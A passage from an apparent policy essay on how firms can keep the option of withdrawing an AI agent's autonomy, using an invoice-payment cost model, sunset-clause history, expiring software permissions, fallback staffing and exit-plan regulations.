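| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI | Launch of GPT-5 | None in 2025, about 2 weeks in 2026 | Newer models | Reversed within days, final 6 months later | Not relevant |

How quickly organizations withdrew or restricted an AI system depended largely on whether the work could stop. OpenAI and Cruise acted within days because OpenAI could delay a training run and Cruise's passengers could take other taxis. The Pentagon had to keep its intelligence work going, so it could remove Claude only as fast as it could install a replacement.

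The organisations also had very different reasons to act. Cruise acted after an accident and OpenAI after a break-in, when the harm was visible and delay would have looked reckless. Klarna's quality problem developed more slowly, and the company was slow to respond. None of them withdrew a broad permission because it had calculated that an agent's expected harm now exceeded its benefit, though a periodic review should lead to decisions of that kind.

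### Withdrawals that nobody reports

These cases are a poor sample of all withdrawals. Reporters wrote about them because they involved a war, an accident, a famous company or angry customers. When a programmer switches from auto mode back to manual approval, or a manager lowers the amount an agent may spend on its own, reporters don't cover it. The published cases probably make withdrawal look harder and more dramatic than it usually is.

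These cases may also make withdrawal look easier than it is, because a firm that works out what it would cost to bring back its clerk and decides not to try leaves no record either. The invoice firm at *h* = 50 is in that position, and it would not appear in any list of failed withdrawals.

Suppose that 100 firms have a good reason to take back some autonomy. Sixty decide it would cost too much and never try, 35 quietly restore an approval step, and five get into a public struggle. Someone who followed the news would see only the five struggles and might conclude that withdrawal rarely works. A survey of only the firms that tried would show that 35 out of 40 managed it without trouble. Counting the 60 that never tried, 35% of the firms with a good reason to withdraw autonomy did so quietly.

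Nobody knows the figures, but vendors could supply some of them. Anthropic, for example, could count how many organisations turned auto mode off after using it for several months, and how many later turned it back on. Its records wouldn't show which firms wanted to turn it off but decided they couldn't. Somebody would have to ask managers which of their agents' permissions they would refuse if they were granting them for the first time to identify those firms.

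## Can sunset clauses overcome these pressures?

A firm could use a sunset clause to make its managers answer that question on a fixed date. Under such a clause, a permission or law ends on that date unless someone renews it. If the invoice firm had let its agent pay without approval for only one year, the approval step would return at the end of the year unless a manager signed a renewal.

### What an expiry date changes

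*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) points out that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in what happens if nobody acts. A legislature can extend a temporary law or repeal a permanent one, so either could last a year or a century. The difference still matters because blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a law, and an expiry date means that people who want to keep the law have to pass an extension.

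An expiry date could help a firm whose managers keep using an agent out of inertia. At a harm of 100 a month, the invoice firm would gain 840 over 24 months by bringing back the clerk, after paying the switching cost of 600. Managers might still leave the agent in place because nobody has asked them to decide. If the permission expires, one of them has to approve another year of losses, and may refuse. Some of the bias toward keeping the agent will probably survive, because people get used to an agent that runs every day and may see it as normal even if its permission has an expiry date.

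Expiry does much less when the obstacle is a real switching cost, because it shifts the burden of action without reducing that cost. At a harm of 50 a month, going back to the clerk still means paying 600 to gain 240, so the firm renews, which is the right decision by its own figures.

An expiry date can also do harm. If the manager who should renew the permission is on holiday, a useful agent stops and invoices pile up. Gersen asks why anyone would spend political effort repealing a law in its second year if it will expire in its third. A manager who notices in March that the agent is paying forged invoices might likewise wait for the December review. Gersen also thinks that temporary laws almost certainly take less effort to pass. A cautious manager who would refuse an agent permanent authority might agree to 30 days, and then to another 30. The clause would then lead the firm to grant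 more autonomy than it otherwise would.

### Whether people believe the date

The cost of going back depends on what people did before the date, and that depends on whether they expected the permission to end.

Suppose the invoice firm's payments department runs the agent, and a risk committee decides each year whether to renew the agent's permission. Keeping a clerk in practice costs the department 5 a month, or 60 a year, and reduces the cost of going back from 600 to 50. That saves the department 550 if the permission lapses, so it is worth paying for whenever the chance of a lapse is above about 11%. Harm turns out to be 50 a month.

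| | Department keeps a fallback | Department drops its fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the fallback during the year | 60 | 0 |
| Cost of going back to the clerk | 50 | 600 |
| Gain from a lapse over 24 months, before that cost | 240 | 240 |
| Committee's best choice on the date | Let the permission lapse and gain 190 | Renew it and avoid a loss of 360 |

Either expectation is self-fulfilling. If the department expects the AI's autonomy to lapse, it prepares, which makes the lapse easy enough for the committee to go through with. If it expects renewal, it drops the fallback, and the committee has to renew.

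The committee would like to promise at the start that it will let the permission lapse at a harm of 50, whatever the department has done. If the department believed this, the firm would end up 130 better off than with renewal, after paying for the clerk's practice. But if the department ignored the promise, keeping the promise would cost the firm 360. The department can work this out, so it has little reason to believe the committee.

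Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, called this kind of problem time inconsistency. A plan is time inconsistent if it is best when policymakers announce it but no longer best once other people have acted on their expectations. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. Once houses are built, the government's best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build there even if the government has said it will not protect them.

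A law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem because it restricts where houses are built, rather than the later decision about dams. The equivalent at the invoice firm would be a rule that the department must keep its fallback. This rule would work even if nobody believed the expiry date. An expiry date alone depends on a threat the committee may have good reasons not to carry out.

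### Sunset reviews in American states

American states have tried expiry dates on a large scale, mostly for government agencies. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the local branch of Common Cause, a public interest group. Agencies would close on a schedule unless the legislature reviewed them and voted to keep them. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) reports that 36 states had some version of the law by 1982, but 12 had stopped using it by 1990. The reviews took a lot of time and money, interest groups lobbied hard, few citizens took part, and fewer agencies closed than people had expected. By 2002, at least 18 states had active laws and at least 13 had repealed, suspended or stopped using theirs.

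Some states kept the reviews but went back to letting agencies continue by default. The Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* (2023) lists a state that ended automatic expiry in 1992, so its legislature must now pass a bill to close an agency.

Texas is one of the more successful cases. According to the Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the state has carried out 603 reviews since 1977. It has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and another 54 whose work it transferred or consolidated. If each of these came from a separate review, about 7% of reviews ended an agency or programme completely and 84% left it in place. In 2001 the commission counted 44 abolished and 11 consolidated. The abolished count has since fallen, so the commission has presumably reclassified some closures whose work continued elsewhere.

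A sunset clause can end an agency without ending the agency's work. In 2025, the Texas legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission expire and gave the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department, so the state still runs a lottery. Similarly, a firm that replaces one vendor's AI agent with another's still has an AI agent paying its invoices.

Guido Calabresi, a judge and legal scholar whom Gersen quotes, thought that sunset laws had abolished only trivial rules that legislatures would probably have repealed anyway. The Texas record partly supports him. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, the sunset process ended 68 types of licence and permit in low-risk fields such as guard dog training. But the legislature has also adopted 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001, and many of these changed how large agencies work. The commission estimates that it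 returns $17 for every $1 the state spends on it, though it has a reason to defend its value, since the legislature nearly abolished it in 1993.

The main benefit of a sunset review seems to be the changes that people accept in return for renewal. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes the process as a bargaining tool that makes the legislature's veto credible. A payments department that wants to keep its AI agent might similarly agree to a lower limit on what the agent can pay without human approval. But it will make concessions only if it thinks the permission could really end. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a statistical study which found that sunset laws worked best when the threat of expiry was credible and lawmakers had to actively choose to renew. The study found associations that varied a lot from state to state, so credible threats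 may not have caused all the gains.

### Federal laws that Congress renewed

The research tax credit, which lets American companies deduct part of their research spending from their tax bills, began in 1981 as a temporary measure. Congress extended it 16 times and made it permanent in 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions that Expired in 2014 ("Tax Extenders")*, the credit was one of 52 temporary tax provisions that expired at the end of 2014, all of which Congress extended in a law that the president signed almost a year later.

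By then companies had good reason to treat the expiry dates as a formality. Gersen notes that temporary laws also let interest groups lobby for benefits and let legislators extract something in return, so both may gain from repeated renewals. An AI vendor would likewise have a reason to press its case before each renewal of an agent's permission. Kysar (2011) argues that sunset provisions tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, the benefits usually cited in their defence.

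Sunset clauses had more mixed results in the Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress could not agree in time, so it extended the deadline by three months. In March 2006 it made 14 of the provisions permanent and renewed the other two, which it went on extending for years. In 2015 the expiry of those two gave critics the leverage to end the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Both provisions lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on another extension. The expiry dates changed the law, but only for the provisions that Congress had kept temporary.

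### Federal laws that lapsed

In 1994 Congress banned the sale of certain assault weapons for ten years. Several members proposed to make the ban permanent, but it expired in 2004. Its opponents had enough votes to block a renewal, so they didn't need to pass a repeal.

The ban was also easy to let lapse because nobody had to be hired or trained before gun shops could sell the weapons again. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends less on the temporary policy itself than on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply after a lapse. Enough legislators could accept the gun laws that applied without the ban, but few could accept the higher taxes that research companies would pay after a lapse. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's permission should be more likely to lapse if a clerk is available to do the work than if nobody is.

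The ban is a poor model for an agent's permission in one respect, because it was a restriction and its expiry gave people back a freedom. When an agent's permission expires, the firm's staff have to take work back. The ban is more like a firm's decision to bring back manual approval "for 90 days" after an accident. Staff only have to wait for the approval step to disappear, so the expiry date favours the agent's autonomy. A firm that wants to use expiry as a precaution should put the date on the permission and make the safeguard permanent.

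Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has lapsed too, with little effect so far. It lets American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from communications companies without a warrant. Congress created it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

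Section 702, a surveillance authority so important that it looked certain to survive, lapsed on 12 June 2026. The House had voted 235 to 191 in April to extend it until 2029, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 in June against taking up the bill. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had opposed an extension since the president chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, so the lapse was partly due to a dispute about an appointment.

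The agencies kept collecting messages because a court approves the collection for a year at a time, and each approval runs its full term even if the law behind it expires. The court gave its latest approval in March, and it lasts until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026). Legislators could let the law expire partly because they had nine months before the collection stopped.

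A firm could let an agent's permission expire without ending its access. If the permission ends on 31 December but the agent's access token for the bank is valid until the following September, the agent can keep making payments unless someone cancels the token.

The argument over renewing section 702 shows that the outcome can depend heavily on who decides and when. Officials want the outgoing Congress to renew it because they expect the Democratic majority taking over in January to demand stronger warrant rules, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). One senior senator says the only way to renew it this year is to attach it to a larger bill. Reform groups object that members would then have no separate vote on warrants. A firm that renewed all its AI agents' permissions in one annual budget decision would have the same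 problem, since nobody would reject the budget over one agent.

### Expiring permissions in computing

Software companies have made permissions expire for years, and the results depend on what it takes to renew them.

Google's Android removes sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera or location, from apps that the user has not opened for a few months. Google introduced this in 2020 and extended it to older phones from late 2021. Using an app renews its permissions, so only unused ones expire, and losing them causes almost no disruption. The invoice agent works every day, so it would never lose its main permission this way. But it might also hold permissions it has never needed, for instance to pay suppliers abroad. Removing these automatically, before anyone came to depend on them, would limit what an attacker could do with the agent.

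In 2024 Apple tested a version of its Mac software that asked users every week whether an app could continue to record the screen. Users complained, and Apple released the software with a monthly prompt. A later update showed fewer prompts to people who regularly used such an app. These people depended on the permission most, so the prompts annoyed them most and were least likely to change their minds. Apple's decision to ask less often was sensible, but it shows that frequent renewals can be hard to sustain.

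Web certificates, by contrast, have to be renewed more and more often. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real owner of a web address. Browser makers and certificate issuers cut its maximum life from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and have agreed to cut it to 100 days in 2027 and 47 in 2029. Website owners can cope because software renews the certificates for them. At each renewal the issuer's computers check a simple fact, that the applicant still controls the address, and nobody reconsiders whether the website should exist.

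A firm could set up an agent's permission in the same way, with software that renews it each week if recorded errors stay below a limit. This would catch a sudden rise in those errors faster than an annual review, but it would miss a forged invoice that nobody had recognised as forged. The permission could also be renewed for a year without anyone deciding whether it should continue. Automatic expiry can also stop a service that nobody decided to stop. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain.

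Access reviews are the closest parallel to a human review of an agent's permissions. Many companies ask each manager every few months to confirm that their staff still need the access they have. A manager with 12 staff who each have 25 permissions must make 300 decisions. If she removes a permission that someone needs, she will hear about it the next morning, but she will probably never hear about one she keeps that nobody needs. Security staff complain that managers often rubber-stamp the whole list. A high approval rate doesn't prove this, but a firm could test its managers much as Anthropic tested programmers, by adding a few permissions that no one should have and counting how many they remove.

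An access review works like a sunset clause only if access ends when the reviewer doesn't respond. In Microsoft's Entra software, an administrator chooses what happens in that case, and the options include removing the access and leaving it unchanged. If the administrator chooses to leave it unchanged, a manager who ignores the review renews all the access under review.

### Thirty-day leases for agents

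*Australian AI agents need expiration dates, not just permissions*, an August 2026 opinion piece in Cyber Daily, proposes giving every working agent an "authority lease" that ends on a fixed date unless a named person renews it. The lease would specify the person responsible, a narrow business purpose, what the agent may access and do, the expiry or review date, and the evidence needed for renewal.

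As a trial, a company would give three agents 30-day leases. Five days before each lease ended, the person responsible would answer four questions: whether the agent's original job still needed doing, whether the agent could do it with fewer permissions, when people had to step in, and how much a mistake by the agent would hurt the business. The company would then count how many permissions it had removed and how many agents no longer justified their authority.

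This is a good way to find forgotten agents and unused permissions. Judging by the Android and access review records, it would probably work best on permissions nobody would miss. But none of the four questions covers what would happen if the agent stopped tomorrow, or who would do its work. The invoice firm could answer all four truthfully without noticing that its clerk had left. The person responsible for the agent also renews the lease, and in most firms that person's department benefits from the savings. Cyber Daily reports no results, so we don't yet know whether companies that tried it withdrew anything important.

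Thirty days may also be too short for a company with many agents. With 200 of them, it would have to decide about 2,400 renewals a year. At 20 minutes each, this would take 800 hours, less than half of one person's working year, so the company could afford to hire someone for it. If it instead spread the work among 200 busy managers, they would probably approve almost everything, as in access reviews. Longer leases for agents that can do little damage would leave more time to review the others.

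### A clause that could work

A better clause for the invoice agent would set an expiry date and also try to limit the disruption a lapse would cause. The table gives one version, with the nearest evidence for each part. That evidence comes from laws, agencies and other software, so firms would need to test every part on agents.

| Part of the clause | Terms for the invoice agent | Nearest evidence |
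|---|---|---|
| Length | Three months at first, then a year | None; the estimate below |
| Reviewer | Someone outside the payments department who did not grant the permission | Texas has a separate commission |
| Evidence | Harm, including harm to outsiders; the current saving; the measured cost of going back | State reviews, with mixed results |
| What happens at expiry | Autonomy falls in stages over three months | Colorado's wind-up year |
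| Emergency renewal | Once, for 14 days | None for the limit |
| Trial without the agent's autonomy | One week before each renewal | None |

The first term should be short because dependence grows. Going back cost the invoice firm about 50 in the first week and 600 after a year. If the cost rose steadily, by about 46 a month, it would pass 240 early in the fifth month. At a harm of 50, the firm would let the permission lapse at a three-month review but renew it at an annual one. But forgers may need more than three months to learn to imitate the suppliers' invoices, so an early review may find nothing wrong.

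A firm with several offices could learn more by running the first term as an experiment. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás has studied experimental rules, which apply to a limited group for a limited time so that lawmakers can evaluate them before extending them to everyone. The firm could let the agent make payments without approval in half its offices and keep clerks approving payments in the rest. The comparison would show how much harm the agent adds, and the firm would still have working clerks when the term ended. But it would give up half the saving during the experiment, about 60 over three months.

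An independent reviewer avoids the problem of a department renewing its own agent, but she may have a different bias. People will blame her if she lets the permission lapse and suppliers go unpaid, and she gets no share of the savings if she renews it. She might therefore choose whichever option seems less likely to embarrass her. Requiring her to record the three estimates before she decides would at least let others check her reasoning. The permission should lapse if the department fails to supply the evidence, because otherwise the department could delay the review indefinitely.

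In Colorado, if an agency's authority ends because the legislature fails to act, its regulation goes into a one-year wind-up period, according to *The Sunset Process*, a summary of the state's law. The invoice firm could also withdraw autonomy in stages, beginning by limiting the agent to known suppliers. By the earlier figures, this costs 60 once and lowers the saving from 40 to 30 a month and the harm from 50 to 30. The firm would then gain nothing by going further, so it could stop there. A sudden lapse would have left the committee to choose between spending 600 and renewing everything. Stages let it take back only as much of the agent's autonomy as it can afford to. They also give people time to organise against the next stage, as Anthropic's customers may have done during their 33 days' notice.

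The trial matters most because it tests how disruptive a lapse would be, which an expiry date alone does not change. For one week before each renewal, people approve or make the payments themselves. With a saving of 40 a month, the week costs the firm about 9, plus any extra wages. If the work goes badly, the reviewer learns how disruptive it would be to let the permission lapse, and the department learns that it needs to prepare before the next trial. Knowing the trial is coming also gives the department a reason to keep someone in practice, even if it doubts the committee would ever let the permission end. One week may still make the clerk's performance look better than it would over a longer period, since staff can put off their other work for a few days.

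If a trial fails and the permission expires on schedule, the firm can't pay its bills, but if the reviewer renews it, the department learns that it can fail without consequences. Allowing a single 14-day emergency renewal gives the firm time to find temporary staff, and the agent could keep only its reduced permissions during that period. Congress doesn't limit its own renewals this way, and its repeated extensions of the Patriot Act and the research tax credit show how easily one renewal leads to another.

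The firm could rewrite the limit on the fourteenth day. The date would be more credible if an outside party with its own money at risk helped enforce it. For example, the firm's bank could issue the agent a token that expires when the permission does, and refuse to issue another until the bank receives the signed review and the trial results. An insurer could cover the agent's payments on the same condition. Either arrangement would make an unjustified renewal harder, but the bank or insurer might accept a thin review to keep the firm's business.

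## Which preparations before launch make autonomy reversible?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. Croy recounts one of Collingridge's examples, the car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. People can now measure that pollution easily, but they have difficulty changing the cars.

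The invoice firm faced the same dilemma within a year. Going back to its clerk would have cost about 50 in the first week, but the firm had not yet seen any forged invoices. By the time it had, going back cost 600.

### Choosing what is cheap to correct

Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they fix it. He called the expense of fixing a mistake the control cost. If nobody can know that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost when they fail.

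Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe a drawback of this advice. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few large units, but it gives up economies of scale. Collingridge's case studies of inflexible technology included nuclear power and the American space shuttle, which needed long lead times, a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure. He also described a cycle in energy planning, in which suppliers build power stations to meet expected demand and consumers then find uses for the extra electricity. A firm can repeat this cycle if it buys agents to handle growth and then takes on more work because it has the agents to do it.

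Croy's main objection is that flexibility costs money, and someone who can't predict a technology's effects can't tell how much flexibility to pay for. The mistakes may turn out to be rare or trivial. When a problem is urgent, a less flexible solution may be better. Croy thinks people can usually predict some consequences, and that developers should pursue some correctable options without requiring every option to be correctable. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how people with little power could influence decisions about it.

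Croy's objection is a good reply to anyone who wants flexibility regardless of expense. It matters less to the invoice firm, which knows what a clerk earns and how long it takes to hire one. Although the firm can't predict the harm its agent will do, it can work out how likely serious harm would have to be to justify the expense of a precaution.

### What a fallback is worth

Suppose the firm pays 5 a month to keep a clerk in practice and the manual procedure up to date. The earlier expiry-date example assumed that this would keep the cost of going back at 50. A more cautious figure is 150, because the firm will probably have taken on extra work that one practised clerk can't absorb.

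| | No fallback | With a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly saving from the agent's autonomy | 40 | 35 |
| Cost of going back | 600 | 150 |
| Grant threshold | 40 | 35 |
| Withdrawal threshold over 24 months | 65 | 41.25 |
| Gap between the thresholds | 25 | 6.25 |

The same calculation as before gives the withdrawal threshold: 24(*h* − 35) > 150, so *h* > 41.25. At a harm of 50, the firm with a fallback goes back to its clerk, while the firm without one kept an agent it would not have chosen. With a fallback, the firm also now refuses at the start any agent whose expected harm is between 35 and 40.

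Keeping the fallback for two years costs 120. Suppose the harm then rises and would stay at its new level for another two years. If it rises to 65 or more, even a firm without the fallback does at least as well by going back as by staying, and having the fallback cuts the cost of going back by 450. The fallback is therefore worth buying if the chance of such a rise is above 120/450, or about 27%. If the harm would rise only to 50, going back with the fallback gains 240 and costs 150. The net gain of 90 is less than the 120 spent on the fallback, so a firm that expects nothing worse should do without it.

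These figures leave out the time it takes to replace the agent. A practised clerk might take over within two weeks, while hiring and training a new one might take six months. At a harm of 100, the agent costs the firm 60 a month more than it saves, so the extra five and a half months would cost 330. The fallback is then worth 780 and pays for itself if the chance of trouble is above about 15%.

A fallback is worth even more to outsiders who bear part of the harm. Suppose the total harm is 100 and the firm bears half. The firm withdraws the agent's autonomy only if it has a fallback, in which case it gains 90 and everyone together, including the firm, gains 1,290. The firm therefore has far too little reason to pay for a fallback itself, which is the best argument for requiring firms to keep one.

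### Leaving some of the work with people

The simplest way to keep a clerk in practice is to give her some of the invoices. If she handles a random tenth of the 150 that arrive each day, the firm gives up roughly a tenth of its saving, or 4 a month, which leaves 1 of the 5 for other preparations.

Leaving a share of the invoices with the clerk also lets the firm measure the agent's effect. A firm that hands over every invoice can compare the agent's errors only with last year's, and forgers may have changed their methods since then. Suppose the clerk pays 1% of invoices wrongly, the agent pays 2% wrongly, and later audits find both sets of errors. In a month the clerk would handle about 315 invoices and make about three errors, too few for a reliable comparison. Three months would probably be enough. But a comparison of this size would not reveal a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $2 million.

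The firm has to choose her invoices at random. If the agent sends her only the difficult ones, she may look worse than the agent even if she is better.

Doing a tenth of the work by hand may be too little practice to maintain a skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person who always delegates 90% of their tasks ends up with a skill of about 0.05 out of 1 under the default settings. That figure is only illustrative, but it suggests that firms should concentrate the practice in fewer people. A firm with ten clerks should probably have one of them do all her invoices by hand, rather than have all ten do a tenth of theirs. It should also train a second person in case she leaves.

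### Practising without the agent

Even if the clerk is ready, a lapsed login or an outdated procedure may stop her. A regular drill, like the one-week trial before each renewal, would expose such problems while the firm could still turn the agent back on.

An outage of Microsoft 365 on 12 and 13 November 2026 left many organisations without some of their usual software for about 24 hours. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* reports that residents of Hamilton, New Zealand, could still pay bills at the city council's counter, and that England's NHS Supply Chain could telephone its customers. Brazil had no substitute for the emailed codes that lawyers needed to file documents, so its National Council of Justice suspended court deadlines for two days. The fallbacks that worked were probably ones staff already used in ordinary weeks. The outage did not involve AI agents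 and, like the AI outages, was too short to reveal lasting dependence.

A drill should include handing the work back to the agent. In Eurasia Review's hypothetical example, a hospital's agent orders supplies just before it loses its connection. The supplier ships them, but the agent's records still show the order as unconfirmed, so it may order again when it reconnects. The invoice agent could also pay bills that the clerk already paid during the drill. The firm also needs a stop control that doesn't depend on the agent's login service, since one failure could disable both.

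ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* similarly advises companies to design their fallbacks in advance, whether these are a second model, a reduced service or manual work, and then test them.

### Lowering autonomy by degrees

A firm that can only leave the agent alone or shut it off will put up with a lot of harm before acting. Before launch, it should therefore build and test intermediate settings, such as a payment limit or a list of approved suppliers. Eurasia Review suggests that buyers check whether the organisation can revoke the agent's power to spend while still letting it read records and prepare drafts.

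*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* describes a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and forwards them by email to the right department. At first an expert approved every dispatch. As accuracy improved, the designers dropped this step and had the agent refer only uncertain cases to an expert. But the agent still writes a summary and a justification for every document, as it did when experts read them all, so an expert would have the material she needed if she had to start approving every dispatch again. The design is promising but unproven, because the paper doesn't describe anyone going back to full approval.

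### Permissions for other companies' software

If other companies' software relies on an agent, the agent's maker can give each company its own token, limited to the permissions its product needs and valid until a set date. The maker may end up renewing every token, but it will still learn from the renewals which companies rely on each permission, so it knows whom to warn before restricting that permission.

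Tokens don't stop companies from relying on things that the maker never promised, such as invitations that always go out within a minute. For example, Chubby, an internal service that Google's programs used to coordinate their work, failed so rarely that teams built programs that could not run without it. Google's engineers began deliberately shutting it down in any quarter when it had been more reliable than promised, so that teams would discover these weaknesses early. The maker of a mail agent could similarly hold a few randomly chosen messages for human approval from the first day. The scheduling company in the earlier example would then have designed its product to tolerate a delay.

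### Second suppliers and contracts

A second supplier helps a firm to leave its vendor. The Pentagon had relied on one model in Maven and might have moved faster if it had kept another ready. Even then, the new model doesn't simply take over where the old one stopped. Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told ITPro that as far as he knew, users can't transfer their logins or an unfinished conversation from one model to another. And if the firm spends its 5 a month on a spare agent, its clerk will be no more ready than before.

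Contracts can limit what other people expect. The invoice firm could promise to pay suppliers within 30 days even though its agent usually pays them within one, so it could bring back the clerk without breaking its promise. It could also require its vendor to keep manual approval in the product at a fixed price. A vendor could reserve the right to add an approval step for safety reasons at short notice. Such terms protect the right to withdraw autonomy but do little to make withdrawal feasible. OpenAI had a contractual right to stop supplying Cursor but still changed its mind about doing so.

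None of these preparations stops a rival from keeping a feature that the firm gives up. They may put the firm at a small disadvantage, because a competitor with no fallback saves an extra 5 a month.

### Undoing single actions

Engineers often use "reversible" to mean that an agent's action can be undone. In *GoEX* (2024), an early design of this kind, Patil and colleagues argued that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result, and proposed a system that lets them undo it. The system could roll back a database change, for example, or have a language model write a request that reversed an earlier one. For actions that can't be undone, they proposed limiting the possible damage in advance.

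A more recent technique, which *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* calls write staging, has the agent create a draft or pending record that becomes official only after someone or something confirms it. The firm can then discard a bad payment before the bank sends it, instead of having to recover the money.

Undoing an agent's actions gets harder when it has taken many of them. Yu says the difficulty is reversing the mistakes without also reversing the legitimate actions from the same period. If the invoice agent makes 1,500 payments in two weeks and 30 are wrong, recalling them all would leave the firm owing suppliers for the 1,470 that were correct.

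An undo function lowers *h*, so it can justify giving an agent more autonomy, but it does not lower the 600, because somebody still has to make tomorrow's payments. Write staging can help with both if the firm designs it to. Suppose each payment waits for a day and then goes out automatically unless someone cancels it. The firm could then bring back approval just by changing the setting so that payments wait for the clerk, provided it still employs one.

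### Laws that require exit plans

Financial regulators already make firms plan how they would leave an important supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 28, a firm needs an exit strategy for any outside computing service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to stop using the service without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the service its clients receive. Its exit plans must be documented, "sufficiently tested" and reviewed periodically. They must also cover moving the service to another provider or bringing it back in-house. Under Article 29, the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace before it signs a contract. Article 30 requires the contract to provide for a transition period in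 which the supplier keeps the service running.

A bank that bought an AI agent as an online service to make its payments would very likely have to meet these requirements. But "in-house" can mean a different AI on the bank's own computers, so the bank could comply even if none of its staff were able to approve a payment.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, gives more detailed guidance in *SS2/21*. The guidance concentrates on stressed exits, in which a firm has to leave a supplier that has failed or can't restore the service. Firms should start planning such an exit before they outsource an important service. They should estimate the cost, staff and time it would take, and choose indicators that would trigger it. These indicators are much like withdrawal thresholds that a firm sets before it comes to depend on its agent. The PRA expects firms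 to test their plans "as far as possible" and accepts any form of exit that keeps important services running.

In 2019 the PRA reviewed how insurers would cope if a company that administered their policies failed. It advised insurers that planned to take the work back to consider whether they would need more staff and where those staff would sit. The better contracts let the insurer take over that company's employees. A firm that withdraws autonomy from an AI agent has no employees to take over, so it needs to plan its staffing even more carefully.

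The cloud-switching rules mentioned earlier come from the European Union's *Data Act* (2023). They will often cover AI sold as a cloud service, although the limits of that coverage are unsettled, according to NORDIA Law's *What Does Cloud Switching Under The Data Act Require Of Providers* (2026). Penningtons' *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* explains that the switch should take no more than 30 days after the customer's notice period ends. If that is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX GmbH.

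From 12 January 2027 providers cannot charge customers for switching, though DLA Piper (2025) notes that they can still impose penalties for ending a contract early. The old provider doesn't have to rebuild the service at the new one (Faegre Drinker, 2025), so a customer may have to rebuild its own prompts and workflows. These rules could change, because the European Commission proposed amending the Data Act and other laws in November 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*), but the Act remains in force.

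These rules all cover leaving a supplier. Regulators could extend them to withdrawing AI autonomy by requiring firms to show that people could, within a stated time, go back to making the most important decisions the firms delegate to AI.

### Do exit plans work?

There is little public evidence on how well exit plans work, because few firms have to use them and those that do have little reason to publish the results. One well-documented exit went badly. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved off the computer system it rented from its former owner, Lloyds. Although TSB had spent years preparing, up to 1.9 million customers lost access to online banking, and the bank did not return to normal until December. Regulators later fined it £48.65 million.

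Exit plans can still be useful despite TSB's failure. TSB was moving to a new system, not back to manual work, and it moved most of its customers at once without testing the new system thoroughly enough. The invoice firm could reduce the same risk by restoring approval for one group of suppliers at a time.

### Fallbacks that people stop paying for

A fallback that nobody uses looks like waste, and someone will eventually propose cutting it. The United States shut down Loran-C, a network of radio transmitters that let ships and aircraft find their position without satellites. In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security planned to upgrade the network as a national backup for GPS. But a new administration decided it was obsolete, and the Coast Guard turned off most of the transmitters in February 2010 and the rest later that year. The government expected to save $190 million over five years.

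The decision was defensible, because few people still navigated by Loran-C and GPS has not suffered a long nationwide failure since. But the reliability that made the backup look unnecessary was also why so many people had come to depend on GPS. Congress later changed its mind and in 2018 passed a law requiring a land-based backup for GPS timing within two years, if money was available. The deadline passed without one. By then the Coast Guard had demolished some of the old towers, so the country could not simply switch the network back on.

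Airline pilots remain able to take over from automation because the rules immediately penalise them for falling out of practice. An American airline pilot who hasn't made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days may not fly passengers until requalifying, which is possible in a simulator. Since 2019 American airlines have also had to train pilots to fly by hand in emergencies such as the loss of reliable airspeed readings.

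The content of the practice matters as well as the amount. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their handling of the controls had held up fairly well, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. A clerk who spends her drills entering payments may likewise forget how to spot a forgery. Fake invoices planted to test her attention would also give her this practice.

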